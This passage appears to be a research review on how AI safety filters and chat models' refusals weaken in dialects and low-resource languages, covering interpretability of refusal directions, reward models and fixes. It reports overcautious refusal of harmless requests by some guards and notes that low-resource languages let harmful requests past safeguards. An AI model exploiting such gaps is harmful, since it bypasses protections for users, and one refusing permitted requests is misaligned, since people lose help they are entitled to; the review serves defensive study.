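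A smaller experiment tested for the same pattern in German and Arabic. OpenAI's tool detected 31.9% of the harmful prompts in Standard German and 24.1% in Bavarian, a larger fall than in any of the English dialects. Detection also fell from 27.7% in Modern Standard Arabic to 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. False alarms did not change significantly in either language. This experiment also used one filter and machine-written text, so it is modest evidence that detection is weaker in dialects of other languages too.

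### From the text filter to the image

Kim and colleagues also generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model from 2022. With no guardrail, the dialect of the prompt made little difference to how harmful the images were. Differences appeared when they added PromptGuard, which attaches a learned safety instruction to the prompt. On harmless prompts, it distorted 20% of the images requested in standard English, 40% in Indian English and 50% in Chicano English. They counted an image as distorted if it matched the request much less well than the unguarded image, which a harmless change of style could also cause. Indian English had caused no extra false alarms in the text filters, so one component of a product can work as well for a dialect as for standard English while another works worse.

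The other guardrail, Safe Latent Diffusion, adjusts the image while the model is generating it. It distorted under 1% of harmless images in every dialect, but treating dialects equally is easier for a guardrail that seldom intervenes. It left 78% to 88% of harmful images harmful, as measured by one image classifier, compared with under 10% for PromptGuard.

### Balanced data and the worst-group objective

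Kim and colleagues tested whether training data caused the gap by training their own version of NSFW-T's classifier on different mixtures of standard and dialect prompts, ten times for each mixture. They divided the prompts into 12 groups, with one harmful and one harmless group for each of the six varieties of English.

When trained only on standard English, the classifier was 95.0% accurate on average but 68.2% accurate in its worst group. Its false-alarm rates in dialects differed from its rate in standard English by an average of 11.5 points. When it was trained on equal amounts of all six varieties, worst-group accuracy was 99.95% and the difference in false-alarm rates disappeared. The total amount of training data was the same, so the improvement came from the mixture alone.

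Developers rarely have that much dialect text, so the researchers also tested two ways of making better use of a small amount. Ordinary training minimises the average error, and a group with few examples barely affects the average. Balanced sampling draws equally from all 12 groups at each training step, so the classifier sees the rare examples many times. Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) also samples equally, but it minimises the error of whichever group is currently doing worst rather than the average error.

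| Training data | Method | Worst-group accuracy | Average difference in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% standard English | ordinary | 68.2% | 11.5 points |
| 99.5% standard English | ordinary | 84.6% | 5.2 points |
| 99.5% standard English | balanced sampling | 90.8% | 3.0 points |
| 99.5% standard English | GroupDRO | 91.5% | 2.9 points |
| Equal shares | ordinary | 99.95% | 0.0 points |

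Balanced sampling achieved nearly all of GroupDRO's improvement, which suggests that training on enough dialect examples matters more than GroupDRO's objective. The evidence for this comparison is thin because worst-group accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 17 to 20 points. Ten runs therefore cannot reliably separate 84.6% from 90.8%, let alone 90.8% from 91.5%. The improvement from adding equal shares of dialect data, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

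Once dialect data made up 1% of the training set, or roughly 40 prompts, all three methods brought the average difference below 0.2 points. This is encouraging, but the task was unusually easy. The harmless prompts were everyday scenes of animals, food and landscapes from one source, and the harmful prompts came from another. A classifier could therefore succeed partly by recognising each source's style. Forty examples are unlikely to help as much with a filter that has to judge real users' requests.

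### One language, different local meanings

The same word can also mean different things in different varieties of a language. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, give the example of a Mandarin word that means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan and often "wife" elsewhere. The three, who work for Chunghwa Telecom's research arm, adapted Llama Guard 3 to Taiwanese usage with prompts from a local chatbot and a popular discussion forum.

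The test had 665 prompts, 133 of them harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed 58 of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 14 harmless ones. After the additional training, it missed eight and wrongly flagged one. About 69% of the original misses used a style of rhetorical question, common on Taiwanese forums, that presents a hostile remark as idle curiosity. Others used Taiwanese Hokkien words written in Chinese characters.

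Qwen3Guard, which had far more Mandarin in its training data, flagged 21 harmless prompts in its strict setting, 18 of them about politics. One asked for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. The annotators treated this as ordinary civic discussion, but a guard built for another Mandarin-speaking market might reasonably apply a different rule, and more Mandarin data alone would not settle that disagreement.

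TWGuard had an advantage in this test because the test prompts came from the same sources as its training data, and the same team had labelled both. Existing moderation tools had also scored the harmless prompts as low in toxicity, which makes a false-alarm rate of 0.2% easier to reach. Still, a version trained on only 1,078 examples caught 97.7% of the harmful prompts with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. A small team may therefore be able to adapt a guardrail to local language use if it can find people to label local text.

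### Reclaimed slurs

The word behind much of the 2019 gap still causes problems for current systems. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four guards and four general models on 300 posts. Each post contained one of three reclaimed slurs (one racist, one homophobic and one sexist), which some members of the targeted group use among themselves with pride or affection. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and in about 59% of posts a majority considered the use reclaimed.

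The systems agreed poorly with the community's labels, with Cohen's kappa ranging from –0.10, slightly worse than chance, to 0.30. For the racial slur, kappa was negative for nearly every system and was 0.04 at best. WildGuard, a guard built to screen requests to chatbots, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Platforms also use such guards to moderate posts.

The models and annotators disagreed partly because they were given different instructions. The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the community in question, but the basic prompt for the models did not mention this. The models therefore had less information, since the author's identity can determine whether a slur is affectionate or hostile. When a longer prompt stated the assumption and defined reclaimed use, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 improved, while Llama 3 and WildChat got worse.

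Changing the rules can also make a guard more lenient without making it more discerning. When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed, its average estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Its F1 score for finding reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but the guard also became more likely to miss real abuse.

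### Chat models' own refusals

There is much less evidence on whether chat models refuse harmful requests less often in dialect, but there are reasons to suspect that they might. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research that found African American English in only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. It also cites research that found that reward models, which score candidate answers during later training, were about 4% less accurate on text in the dialect.

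Haq and Saldías report a "dialect jailbreak" in their own experiment, but the data do not support that name for African American English. They asked two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B, to complete about 2,200 sentences from Wikipedia on gender, race, religion and politics. Only the instruction was in dialect, and it had the same wording every time. In other versions, the instruction was in standard English and the user stated a race or nationality.

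Qwen never refused. Gemma gave 1,743 answers that the researchers counted as refusals, but only 38 were explicit. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Gemma gave 630 evasions when the user said he was Black and 116 when the instruction was in African American English. The researchers attribute this difference to dialect, but there were only 95 evasions when the instruction was in standard English and the user stated no identity. Most of the difference therefore came from leaving out the statement of identity, and African American English produced slightly more evasions than standard English. Singaporean English produced fewer, with 16. These results don't measure safety directly, because the task was to complete sentences from Wikipedia, which is not a harmful request.

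More direct tests exist for Arabic. *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) sent 500 harmful prompts in Arabic dialects to seven chat models and found unsafe-response rates between 0.2% and 4.6%. GPT-4o mini had the highest rate, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-plus gave four unsafe answers in 1,000 combined attempts. The LLM judge agreed with a human on only 77.7% of a sample of answers, so small differences between models mean little. The overall rate for dialect prompts also cannot show whether dialect made the models less safe, because that requires a comparison with the same requests in standard Arabic.

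*SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) compares models' safety in Modern Standard Arabic with their safety in Egyptian, Syrian, Saudi, Lebanese and Moroccan varieties, using 8,270 harmful prompts that each appear in all six. It averages a model's unsafe-response rate over categories of harm, and defines the model's "dialect shift" as the average in a dialect minus the average in standard Arabic. It then compares the change in each category with that overall shift. If a model's average rate fell by two percentage points in Egyptian but its rate for self-harm rose by five, the self-harm category would deviate by seven points.

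In tests of Arabic models including Fanar 2, ALLaM 2 and Karnak 1, the order from safest to least safe was largely the same in every variety of Arabic. But a model's score in Modern Standard Arabic did not predict whether dialect would make it more or less safe, or by how much. A developer therefore cannot estimate a model's score in Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic by applying a fixed correction to its Modern Standard Arabic score.

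Refusals of harmless requests need the same comparison. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) notes that Arabic speakers also write in Arabizi, which uses Latin letters, and that many harmless questions about news, medicine or law share vocabulary with harmful ones. Before any safety intervention, the five Arabic-capable models in the study had different combinations of refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. The paper therefore recommends setting a target for both rates and keeping an intervention only if it moves the model being tested towards that target.

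## Studies of what happens inside the models

A model that helps with a harmful request in Yoruba may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and still not refused. The answer looks the same either way, but a model that cannot tell harmful Yoruba from harmless Yoruba has to learn more of the language, while one that can may only need an adjustment.

Two other explanations concern how either fault arose. Safety training may never have covered the language, or it may have used a training signal that was close to noise because the reward model could not judge answers in that language. More than one of these explanations can be true at once.

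Researchers have tried to separate them by examining a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. This requires access to the model's internals, so the evidence comes from open models.

### How to read a harmfulness score

An LLM processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of several thousand numbers. Researchers record the list for the last token of a prompt, by which point the model has processed the whole request. They average these lists over many harmful prompts and over many harmless ones, then subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The difference is called a direction, and it shows how the numbers change, on average, when a prompt is harmful.

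If *v* is this direction, scaled to a length of 1, and *h*(*x*) is the list of activations for a prompt *x*, then the prompt's harmfulness score is

*s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

Suppose each list has only two numbers. Harmful English prompts average (8, 9) and harmless ones average (2, 1). The difference is (6, 8), which has a length of 10, so *v* is (0.6, 0.8).

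| Prompt | Activations | Score |
|---|---|---|
| English, harmful | (8, 9) | 12.0 |
| English, harmless | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| Swahili, harmful | (5, 4) | 6.2 |
| Swahili, harmless | (1, 0) | 0.6 |

If the model refuses whenever the score is above 7, it refuses the harmful English prompt but answers the harmful Swahili one. The score still separates harmful prompts from harmless ones in Swahili, since 6.2 is well above 0.6. A lower threshold, such as 3.5, would correct the error, as it would for a filter whose scores are all lower in one language. A real model has no explicit threshold, but strengthening the harmfulness signal makes it more likely to refuse.

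### Three small models in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues looked for this pattern in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using machine translations of the same 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource languages. They still answered about 90% of the harmless requests in the low-resource languages. In the table, the first figure is the share of harmful requests refused and the second is the share of harmless requests refused.

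| Language | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5% / 0.4% | 97.9% / 2.0% | 92.7% / 0.4% |
| Hindi | 66.3% / 3.4% | 92.7% / 1.4% | 67.0% / 1.2% |
| Swahili | 22.9% / 9.0% | 86.2% / 1.0% | 38.6% / 0.8% |
| Khmer | 31.1% / 7.0% | 74.3% / 5.4% | 44.8% / 5.2% |
| Amharic | 4.4% / 5.4% | 72.7% / 14.4% | 9.8% / 7.0% |
| Yoruba | 43.5% / 39.8% | 66.6% / 30.4% | 20.8% / 9.8% |

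Qwen refused more harmful requests in Yoruba than in any other low-resource language. But it refused almost as many harmless requests in Yoruba, so its refusals there had little to do with whether a request was harmful.

The rates also do not show how often the models gave a harmful answer when they did not refuse. Some of the answers were probably deflections, especially in Amharic. Oppong and colleagues found that Amharic prompts often led small open models, including a version of Qwen2.5, to repeat the prompt or produce corrupted script.

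To find out whether the models had detected the harm, Aziz and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in all 23. In most languages, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one over 85% of the time, and even the weakest results were far above the 50% expected by chance. In several languages, the scores separated harmful from harmless prompts well, yet the models refused very few. As in the Swahili example, harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Strengthening the signal restored many refusals, and low-resource languages needed a larger increase.

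This is good evidence that the models contained some information about harm that they did not act on, but weaker evidence that they understood the requests. The harmful prompts came from sets of dangerous requests and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, so they differ in topic as well as harm. A model that recognised the Amharic word for "bomb" and little else could still distinguish many of the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

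### Whether languages share a refusal signal

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, had reached a different conclusion using an earlier version of the same test set, in 14 languages. They computed a separate direction for each language and found that these were nearly parallel, so the models represent the difference between harmful and harmless in much the same way across languages. Adding the English direction cut Gemma's compliance with harmful requests to zero in most languages.

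Yoruba was the exception. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 1.9% in English. Adding the English signal only roughly halved Gemma's compliance in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts. In languages other than English, the two lie closer together in the model's activations, so the model cannot classify them decisively.

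The paper's own figures fit this explanation only partly. Its measure of separation, the silhouette score, is near 0 when two groups overlap and 1 when they are tight and far apart. For Llama, the score was 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. Separation was better in Yoruba than in German, yet the model complied with only 3.5% of harmful requests in German. Something other than separation must explain most of the difference in compliance between the two languages.

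The two papers also conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The silhouette score reflects how compact the groups are, while Aziz and colleagues' test measures only whether harmful prompts rank higher along one direction. Two groups can be loosely clustered and still rank in the right order.

Ivanova (2026) points out in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* that Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in Wang and colleagues' set. Ivanova added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and tested Qwen2.5 14B.

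| Language | Complied with harmful requests | After adding the English refusal signal | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | – | 0.36 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 1% | 0.17 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | – | 0.09 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 41% | 0.05 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 43% | 0.07 |

In these results, separation roughly follows compliance, which supports Wang and colleagues' explanation better than their own figures do. The results also limit the claim that the signal is universal. The Belarusian direction was close to the English one, but the Bashkir and Tajik directions diverged from it at the layer where the researchers measured them, although both lined up better with English at other layers. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik had no reliable effect in any language, perhaps because the model refuses too rarely in those two languages to provide a clear signal.

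The English signal cut compliance by nearly 50 points in both Bashkir and Tajik, an effect Ivanova describes as partial. The size of the drop suggests that the model can refuse in these languages but seldom does.

Similarity to a better-resourced language does not guarantee protection. Belarusian probably benefits from its similarity to Russian. Tajik is largely intelligible to Persian speakers, yet it had the highest compliance, possibly because Tajik uses Cyrillic script and Persian uses Arabic script. Ivanova counts every answer that was not a refusal as compliance. In Belarusian, 24.7% of answers counted as compliance, but only about 16% were successful attacks. The Bashkir and Tajik figures may also include many deflections, and no native speaker checked the translations.

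### Where detection itself fails

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) made a stricter comparison in *Minionese*, pairing each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless one of similar length and structure in which only the harmful phrase was changed. They translated the pairs into 17 other languages, then tested whether a simple classifier could tell the harmful prompts from the harmless ones using the activations of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

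The classifier did well in languages with a moderate amount of data, such as Turkish, Hindi and Swahili, even where the models often failed to refuse. In Yoruba and Zulu, however, it performed close to chance in the later layers. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that in most languages the harm signal is present but too weak to trigger a refusal, while in some of the lowest-resource languages the signal itself breaks down.

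This qualifies Aziz and colleagues' result for Yoruba. Their harmful and harmless prompts differed in topic, which makes them easier to separate, and they measured the separation in the middle layers. A small model may therefore represent that a Yoruba prompt concerns weapons but not whether the request is harmful, or it may represent both and lose the distinction between harmful and harmless requests before it produces an answer.

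In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) traced how Sarvam-30B, an Indian reasoning model, goes from detecting a harmful prompt to refusing it. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only a few of its many specialised sub-networks, or experts. The researchers compared English with Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam, again using matched harmful and harmless prompts.

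In the middle of the network, the harmfulness directions for English and the Indian languages were nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 (1 means identical). But the signal was weaker in the Indian languages, where the average harmful and harmless prompts were only about 60–67% as far apart as in English. Later layers differed more. The experts most associated with harm overlapped considerably between English and the Indian languages in the middle layers, but no more than chance would predict in the last layer. The model thus seems to detect harm similarly across languages but to produce refusals through parts that vary by language.

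Strengthening the detection signal at every step of the answer made Sarvam-30B refuse 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. When the prompt was in an Indian language, the model wrote most of its reasoning in Latin script. Reasoning mostly in English was evidently not enough to make it refuse harmful prompts as often as it does in English.

### When the gap appears in training

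*The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) examined the role of training. It measured how often versions of Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to translated requests, excluding irrelevant answers. The low-resource languages were Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | High-resource | Low-resource | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% | 3.0 points |
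| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 21.4 points |
| Trained on translated safety examples | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 points |
| Then trained with a translated reward model | 66.0% | 78.0% | 12.0 points |

Before safety training, the model was about equally unsafe in every language. The gap opened because training helped much more in some languages than in others. (The paper's stated reductions for high-resource languages are three points too large, apparently because it subtracts from the low-resource starting rate.)

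Shen and colleagues translated the same safety examples into every language, and a gap of about 13 points still appeared, which suggests that lack of coverage is not the whole explanation. They attribute the gap to the shortage of text in low-resource languages in the first stage of training, which leaves later safety training little to build on.

Their direct test of that idea is weak. They repeated the safety training on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with additional multilingual training. Its harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap did not narrow. Poor translation is another possible cause. The team used a fairly small translation model, and garbled safety examples in Kamba would teach a model little even if it had already read a lot of Kamba.

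### Reward models near chance

For the last row of the table, Shen and colleagues used a reward model they had trained on translated preference data. It picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, about the same as guessing. A reward model at 50% gives the worse answer the higher score half the time, so training on its scores pushes the main model in no consistent direction.

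Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) build on this near-chance figure in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, a position paper drawing on 207 studies. They argue that safety training after the first stage cannot work properly in low-resource languages, at any model size, because the reward signal in those languages is noise. They conclude that developers should build safety into the first stage. They acknowledge that the figure comes mainly from Shen and colleagues and needs independent replication.

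The figure does not support so strong a conclusion. Shen and colleagues' reward model performed poorly even in high-resource languages, and training with it undid part of the earlier improvement in both groups. Lucas and colleagues' experiment on filters for English dialects also only partly supports their thesis. Further training almost eliminated the gap in overall accuracy, but the filters still missed harmful content at a rate about six points higher for some dialects.

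Stronger reward models are much more accurate, at least in languages with more data. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models in 23 languages other than English, including Hindi, Persian, Indonesian and Ukrainian. The ten best models averaged between 68% and 84% accuracy. On safety questions, they scored about six points lower than in English. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored between 81.9% and 85.2% in every language, while Tülu 2 13B ranged from 57.5% in Persian to 73.6% in German.

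Those languages all have more data than Igbo or Kamba, so the near-chance result may still hold for these two. *Relic* (2025) notes that nearly all open reward models learn from preferences in high-resource languages, and proposes putting a few examples in the models' prompts as a cheaper alternative to retraining. Neither Shen and colleagues' result nor the 2024 benchmark shows how well current reward models judge answers in the lowest-resource languages.

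### Repair by recalibration

If a model detects harm but its scores are too low, a developer could correct the scores without retraining the model. Aziz and colleagues fitted a small classifier to activations from high-resource languages, then adjusted its threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. When the classifier labels a prompt harmful, the method strengthens the harmfulness signal while the model answers.

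Across the six low-resource languages, the refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while the rate for harmless ones rose from 9.9% to 12.7%. The table shows the difference between the two rates, so higher is better.

| Model | No repair | High-resource examples only | With 32 local examples of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
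| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

Local examples were essential for Llama, because a threshold taken from other languages gave worse results than no repair. CAST, an existing method, scored 33.6 with the same data, no better than the unrepaired models, because it increased both kinds of refusal by similar amounts.

The repair barely changed scores on a test of general knowledge and slowed the models by about 2% or less. It also worked on prompts that native speakers had written or edited in formal and colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. On these prompts, the refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 6.0% to 68.1% for Qwen, from 14.9% to 88.7% for Gemma and from 16.2% to 60.4% for Llama.

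Even so, the models failed to refuse a third of harmful requests in the low-resource languages. In Gemma, 93.7% of these failures occurred because the classifier missed the harm, which better calibration could fix. In Qwen, 67.8% occurred after the classifier had flagged the prompt and the method had strengthened the signal. In Amharic, the classifier caught 83.6% of the harmful prompts, but Qwen refused only 32.2%. Qwen may need more training to refuse the Amharic prompts that the classifier detects.

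### Repair by further training

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* tests a more conventional fix. It introduces RefusEU, a set of harmful prompts in 12 European languages, each paired with a preferred refusal and a harmful answer to avoid. The training portion has 2,889 examples per language, or 34,668 in total. The researchers used direct preference optimisation, which learns from such pairs without a separate reward model, so they did not need one that could judge answers in languages such as Latvian.

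The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.1 in which others had already disabled refusals, which makes the effect of the new data easier to see. The table gives average unsafe-response rates. The first figure covers English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the second covers Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, which the paper calls low-resource.

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
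|---|---|---|
| Meta's release | 2.0% / 18.5% | 1.6% / 4.4% |
| Starting point, refusals disabled | 59.8% / 59.0% | 67.2% / 68.7% |
| Trained on English only | 1.8% / 3.3% | 1.2% / 9.1% |
| Trained on the six high-resource languages | 2.6% / 3.9% | 0.6% / 5.2% |
| Trained on all except English | 1.4% / 2.9% | 1.2% / 2.9% |
| Trained on all 12 equally | 1.1% / 6.0% | 0.2% / 0.8% |

Training the 70B model on all 12 languages clearly worked best. Its unsafe rate in Slovenian was 1.5%, compared with 19.8% after training on English alone. Some of the advantage may come from having 12 times as many examples as the English-only training, but the high-resource mix had six times as many and the unsafe rate in Slovenian was still 11.1%.

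The paper concludes that English-only training is not enough, but its figures for the 8B model do not support this. English-only training led to a lower unsafe rate in the less-resourced languages than the balanced mix did. However, it made the model less usable, because the model often answered German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian prompts in another language, so a Slovak speaker might not understand a safe refusal.

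Training barely changed general knowledge scores. But the preferred answer in every training example is a refusal, and the paper does not report whether the models began to refuse harmless requests more often. The starting model also makes the results harder to compare with Meta's release, because a developer would normally add such data to a model whose safety training was intact. The results are weak evidence about Yoruba or Amharic, since even Latvian has more text online than most African languages.

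*LASA* (2026) proposes a way to make safety training depend less on language. The method finds the layer where activations reflect a text's meaning more than its language, trains a small component to extract safety information from that layer, and then trains the model to use the component's output when it answers.

### Whether the findings apply to frontier models

None of these internal studies covers a frontier model (one of the most capable available), and Aziz and colleagues caution that such models may work differently from the three they studied. The general pattern, that detection transfers across languages better than refusal, does extend beyond the smallest models. Kompella and Mahajan found it in Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model. They also found a language gap in a second such model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which complied with 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7% in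 English, but they did not test how that model's refusals develop over the course of an answer.

The size of the gap differs from model to model. Meta's 70B release gave unsafe answers to 4.4% of requests in the six less-resourced European languages, compared with 18.5% for the 8B release. In the behavioural tests, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had almost no gap in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, so there may be little to explain in those languages. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a large gap in African languages, but nobody outside Anthropic can examine its activations to find out why.

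A developer can run these tests on its own models before release. If a model's activations clearly separate harmful from harmless prompts in a language but the model rarely refuses the harmful ones, recalibration with a few dozen local examples is worth trying. If the activations do not separate matched prompts, the model needs more training in that language, and until then a filter that reads the same activations is unlikely to do much better.

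## How far the measurements can be trusted

A model can appear less safe in Swahili than in English even if its guardrails work equally well in both. The translation may have changed the request, the request may never have been harmful, or the grader may make more mistakes in Swahili. These problems can also hide a real gap.

Zhang and colleagues designed an experiment to separate some of these causes. They sent the 315 requests in MultiJail, in each of ten languages, to 61 model configurations ten times, and collected about 1.9 million responses. The configurations come from only 16 models. The researchers ran most of these at four settings that differ mainly in temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Most of the models are smaller or faster ones, such as GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 Fast, and none is a current flagship. GPT-5.2 graded the responses from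 1 to 5. The researchers counted responses with the top two grades as safe, which included clear refusals and refusals that give only general information.

### Separating the model, the language and the prompt

Zhang and colleagues analysed the results with item response theory, which test designers use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of a question. Here the model takes the place of the student, and a safe response counts as a correct answer. The probability of a safe response is

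P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability, with zero giving 50%. The table defines the other symbols and gives values for one invented prompt in Swahili, several of which are close to the averages in the study.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| θ | how safely the model responds in general | 0.9 |
| δ | how much safer (or, if negative, less safe) this model is in this language | −0.3 |
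| β | how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English | 0 |
| γ | how much harder the language makes prompts for all models | 0.1 |
| τ | how much harder this prompt is in this language, beyond what γ explains | 0.5 |
| α | how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones | 2.7 |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. The sum is 2.7 × (0.9 − 0) = 2.43, which gives a 92% chance of a safe response. In Swahili, the sum is 2.7 × [(0.9 − 0.3) − (0 + 0.1 + 0.5)] = 0, which gives 50%. The probability of an unsafe response rises by 42 points, from 8% to 50%. If τ were zero, the chance of a safe response in Swahili would be 79%, so about 13 of those points come from the model and the language, and the other 29 from something about this particular prompt in Swahili.

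A developer could respond to a low δ with more safety training in Swahili, but a high τ is a reason to check the prompt first, since a bad translation may be the cause.

If every Swahili prompt were harder than its English original by the same amount, we could not tell from the data whether the difference came from γ or τ. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked 40 prompts whose relative difficulty seemed to change least between languages, and assumed that τ was close to zero for them. This method can pick the wrong prompts. In a simulation where half of all prompts had a real τ, always in the same direction, 60% of the chosen prompts had one, which is worse than the 50% expected from choosing at random. In simulations closer to the real data, the share was at most 27%.

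The results also depend on the choice of English as the reference language. When the researchers used other languages instead, pairs of the resulting lists of the 100 largest τ values shared an average of only about 55 entries. A large τ is therefore a good reason to have someone check a prompt, but its exact value means little.

The statistical model also gives each configuration a single θ, which assumes that a language model that refuses one kind of harmful request tends to refuse others. That assumption clearly held on MultiJail but only just passed the researchers' threshold on XSafety, the other multilingual test set they used.

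Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the model could predict results in a language it had no data for. Given one safe and one unsafe response, it rated the safe one as more likely to be safe 87.5% of the time. This does not replace testing the language, because a model can rank responses well and still get the overall unsafe-response rate wrong. The researchers did not compare their method with the simple alternative of predicting from each prompt's average result in the other languages.

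### Models that are less safe in English

English was the least safe of the ten languages in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of Grok's, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Claude's five. Many configurations are the same model at different settings, so counting models is a better guide. With one standard configuration per model, English was the least safe language in 6 of 16 models.

The effect in Grok is large. In the eight configurations without step-by-step reasoning, the unsafe-response rate was 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. With reasoning, the rates were 10.0% and 6.8%. DeepSeek's differences are probably much smaller, since its unsafe-response rate averaged only about 3% across all ten languages.

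Grok might have seemed safer in Bengali only because it did not understand the requests. To check this, Zhang and colleagues had another model flag responses that suggested Grok had not understood, such as those that asked for a translation or were in an unrelated language. They then recalculated the rates without the flagged responses.

| Language | Unsafe | Not understood | Unsafe, after correction |
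|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.0% | 0.6% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 15.4% | 4.0% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 14.7% | 1.8% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 12.3% | 0.7% | 12.5% |

Incomprehension explains very little of the difference. The researchers defined incomprehension narrowly, counting any response that engaged with the content as understanding, and a broader label such as deflection would have caught more. But they would have had to exclude over 40% of the Bengali responses to bring Bengali up to the English rate. They also read 300 pairs of responses from configurations that were least safe in English, and found detailed help in English alongside short refusals in low-resource languages.

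The reversal appeared again on XSafety, in 22 of 53 configurations, but not in the same ones. Eight fewer Grok configurations showed it, and eight GPT configurations showed it for the first time. Zhang and colleagues take its recurrence as evidence that it is not specific to Grok on one test set. The change in configurations also means that a model can be least safe in English on one test set and not on another. Each XSafety prompt was run only once, so some of the change may be noise.

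Nobody has established the cause. The MultiJail prompts were originally in English, so they may work better in English than in translation. Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely because all the models received the same prompts and most did not show the pattern. That argument is reasonable but incomplete, because the same wording can affect one company's models more than another's. In their Korean study, Lee and colleagues found that translation weakened elaborate English jailbreaks much more for some models than for others.

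Researchers should not assume that English is the safe baseline. A study that looked only for languages worse than English would have found no problem with Grok, even though English speakers were getting the most harmful answers.

### Mistranslated prompts

Zhang and colleagues compared τ with four automatic measures of translation quality. Better translations had slightly lower τ, with a correlation of about −0.10, so translation quality explains about 1% of the variation in τ (the square of the correlation).

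That figure may be too low, because the automatic measures are poor. Their correlation with native speakers' ratings averaged 0.29 in Bengali, 0.24 in Thai and 0.09 in Chinese. The native speakers' ratings correlated even more weakly with τ, but bad translations were too rare to affect a correlation much. Of 945 translations, the speakers rated 40 as poor or unintelligible and found noticeable problems in another 66. The average τ was 0.58 for the poor translations and 0.13 for the good ones. No native speakers rated the Swahili and Javanese translations, although those languages had the largest shares of prompts that were harder than in English.

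Rare translation errors can still be overrepresented among the worst results. Among the 50 largest values of τ in the three languages that native speakers checked, Zhang and colleagues found six severe mistranslations, compared with about two expected by chance. In one, a request about how to hot-wire a car became a question about warming a car in Bengali. Across all configurations, 57% of responses to the Bengali version counted as unsafe, compared with 12% for the Chinese version, which was closer to the original. Explaining how to warm up a car is harmless, though some models may have inferred the intended meaning from the rest of the sentence.

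The hot-wiring request, in different languages, accounts for the five largest values of τ in the study. It also affects the paper's finding that prompt-specific gaps are largest for physical harms such as theft and weapons. Theft has the highest average τ in the top 100, at 4.02 over 18 entries, but at least seven of those entries are this request. Without them, the average would be about 2.1, and theft would rank about fourteenth of 17 categories. The result for weapons does not depend on this request. Mistranslation may not fully explain these high values, since τ was nearly as high in Thai, and the Thai version was not among the six severe mistranslations.

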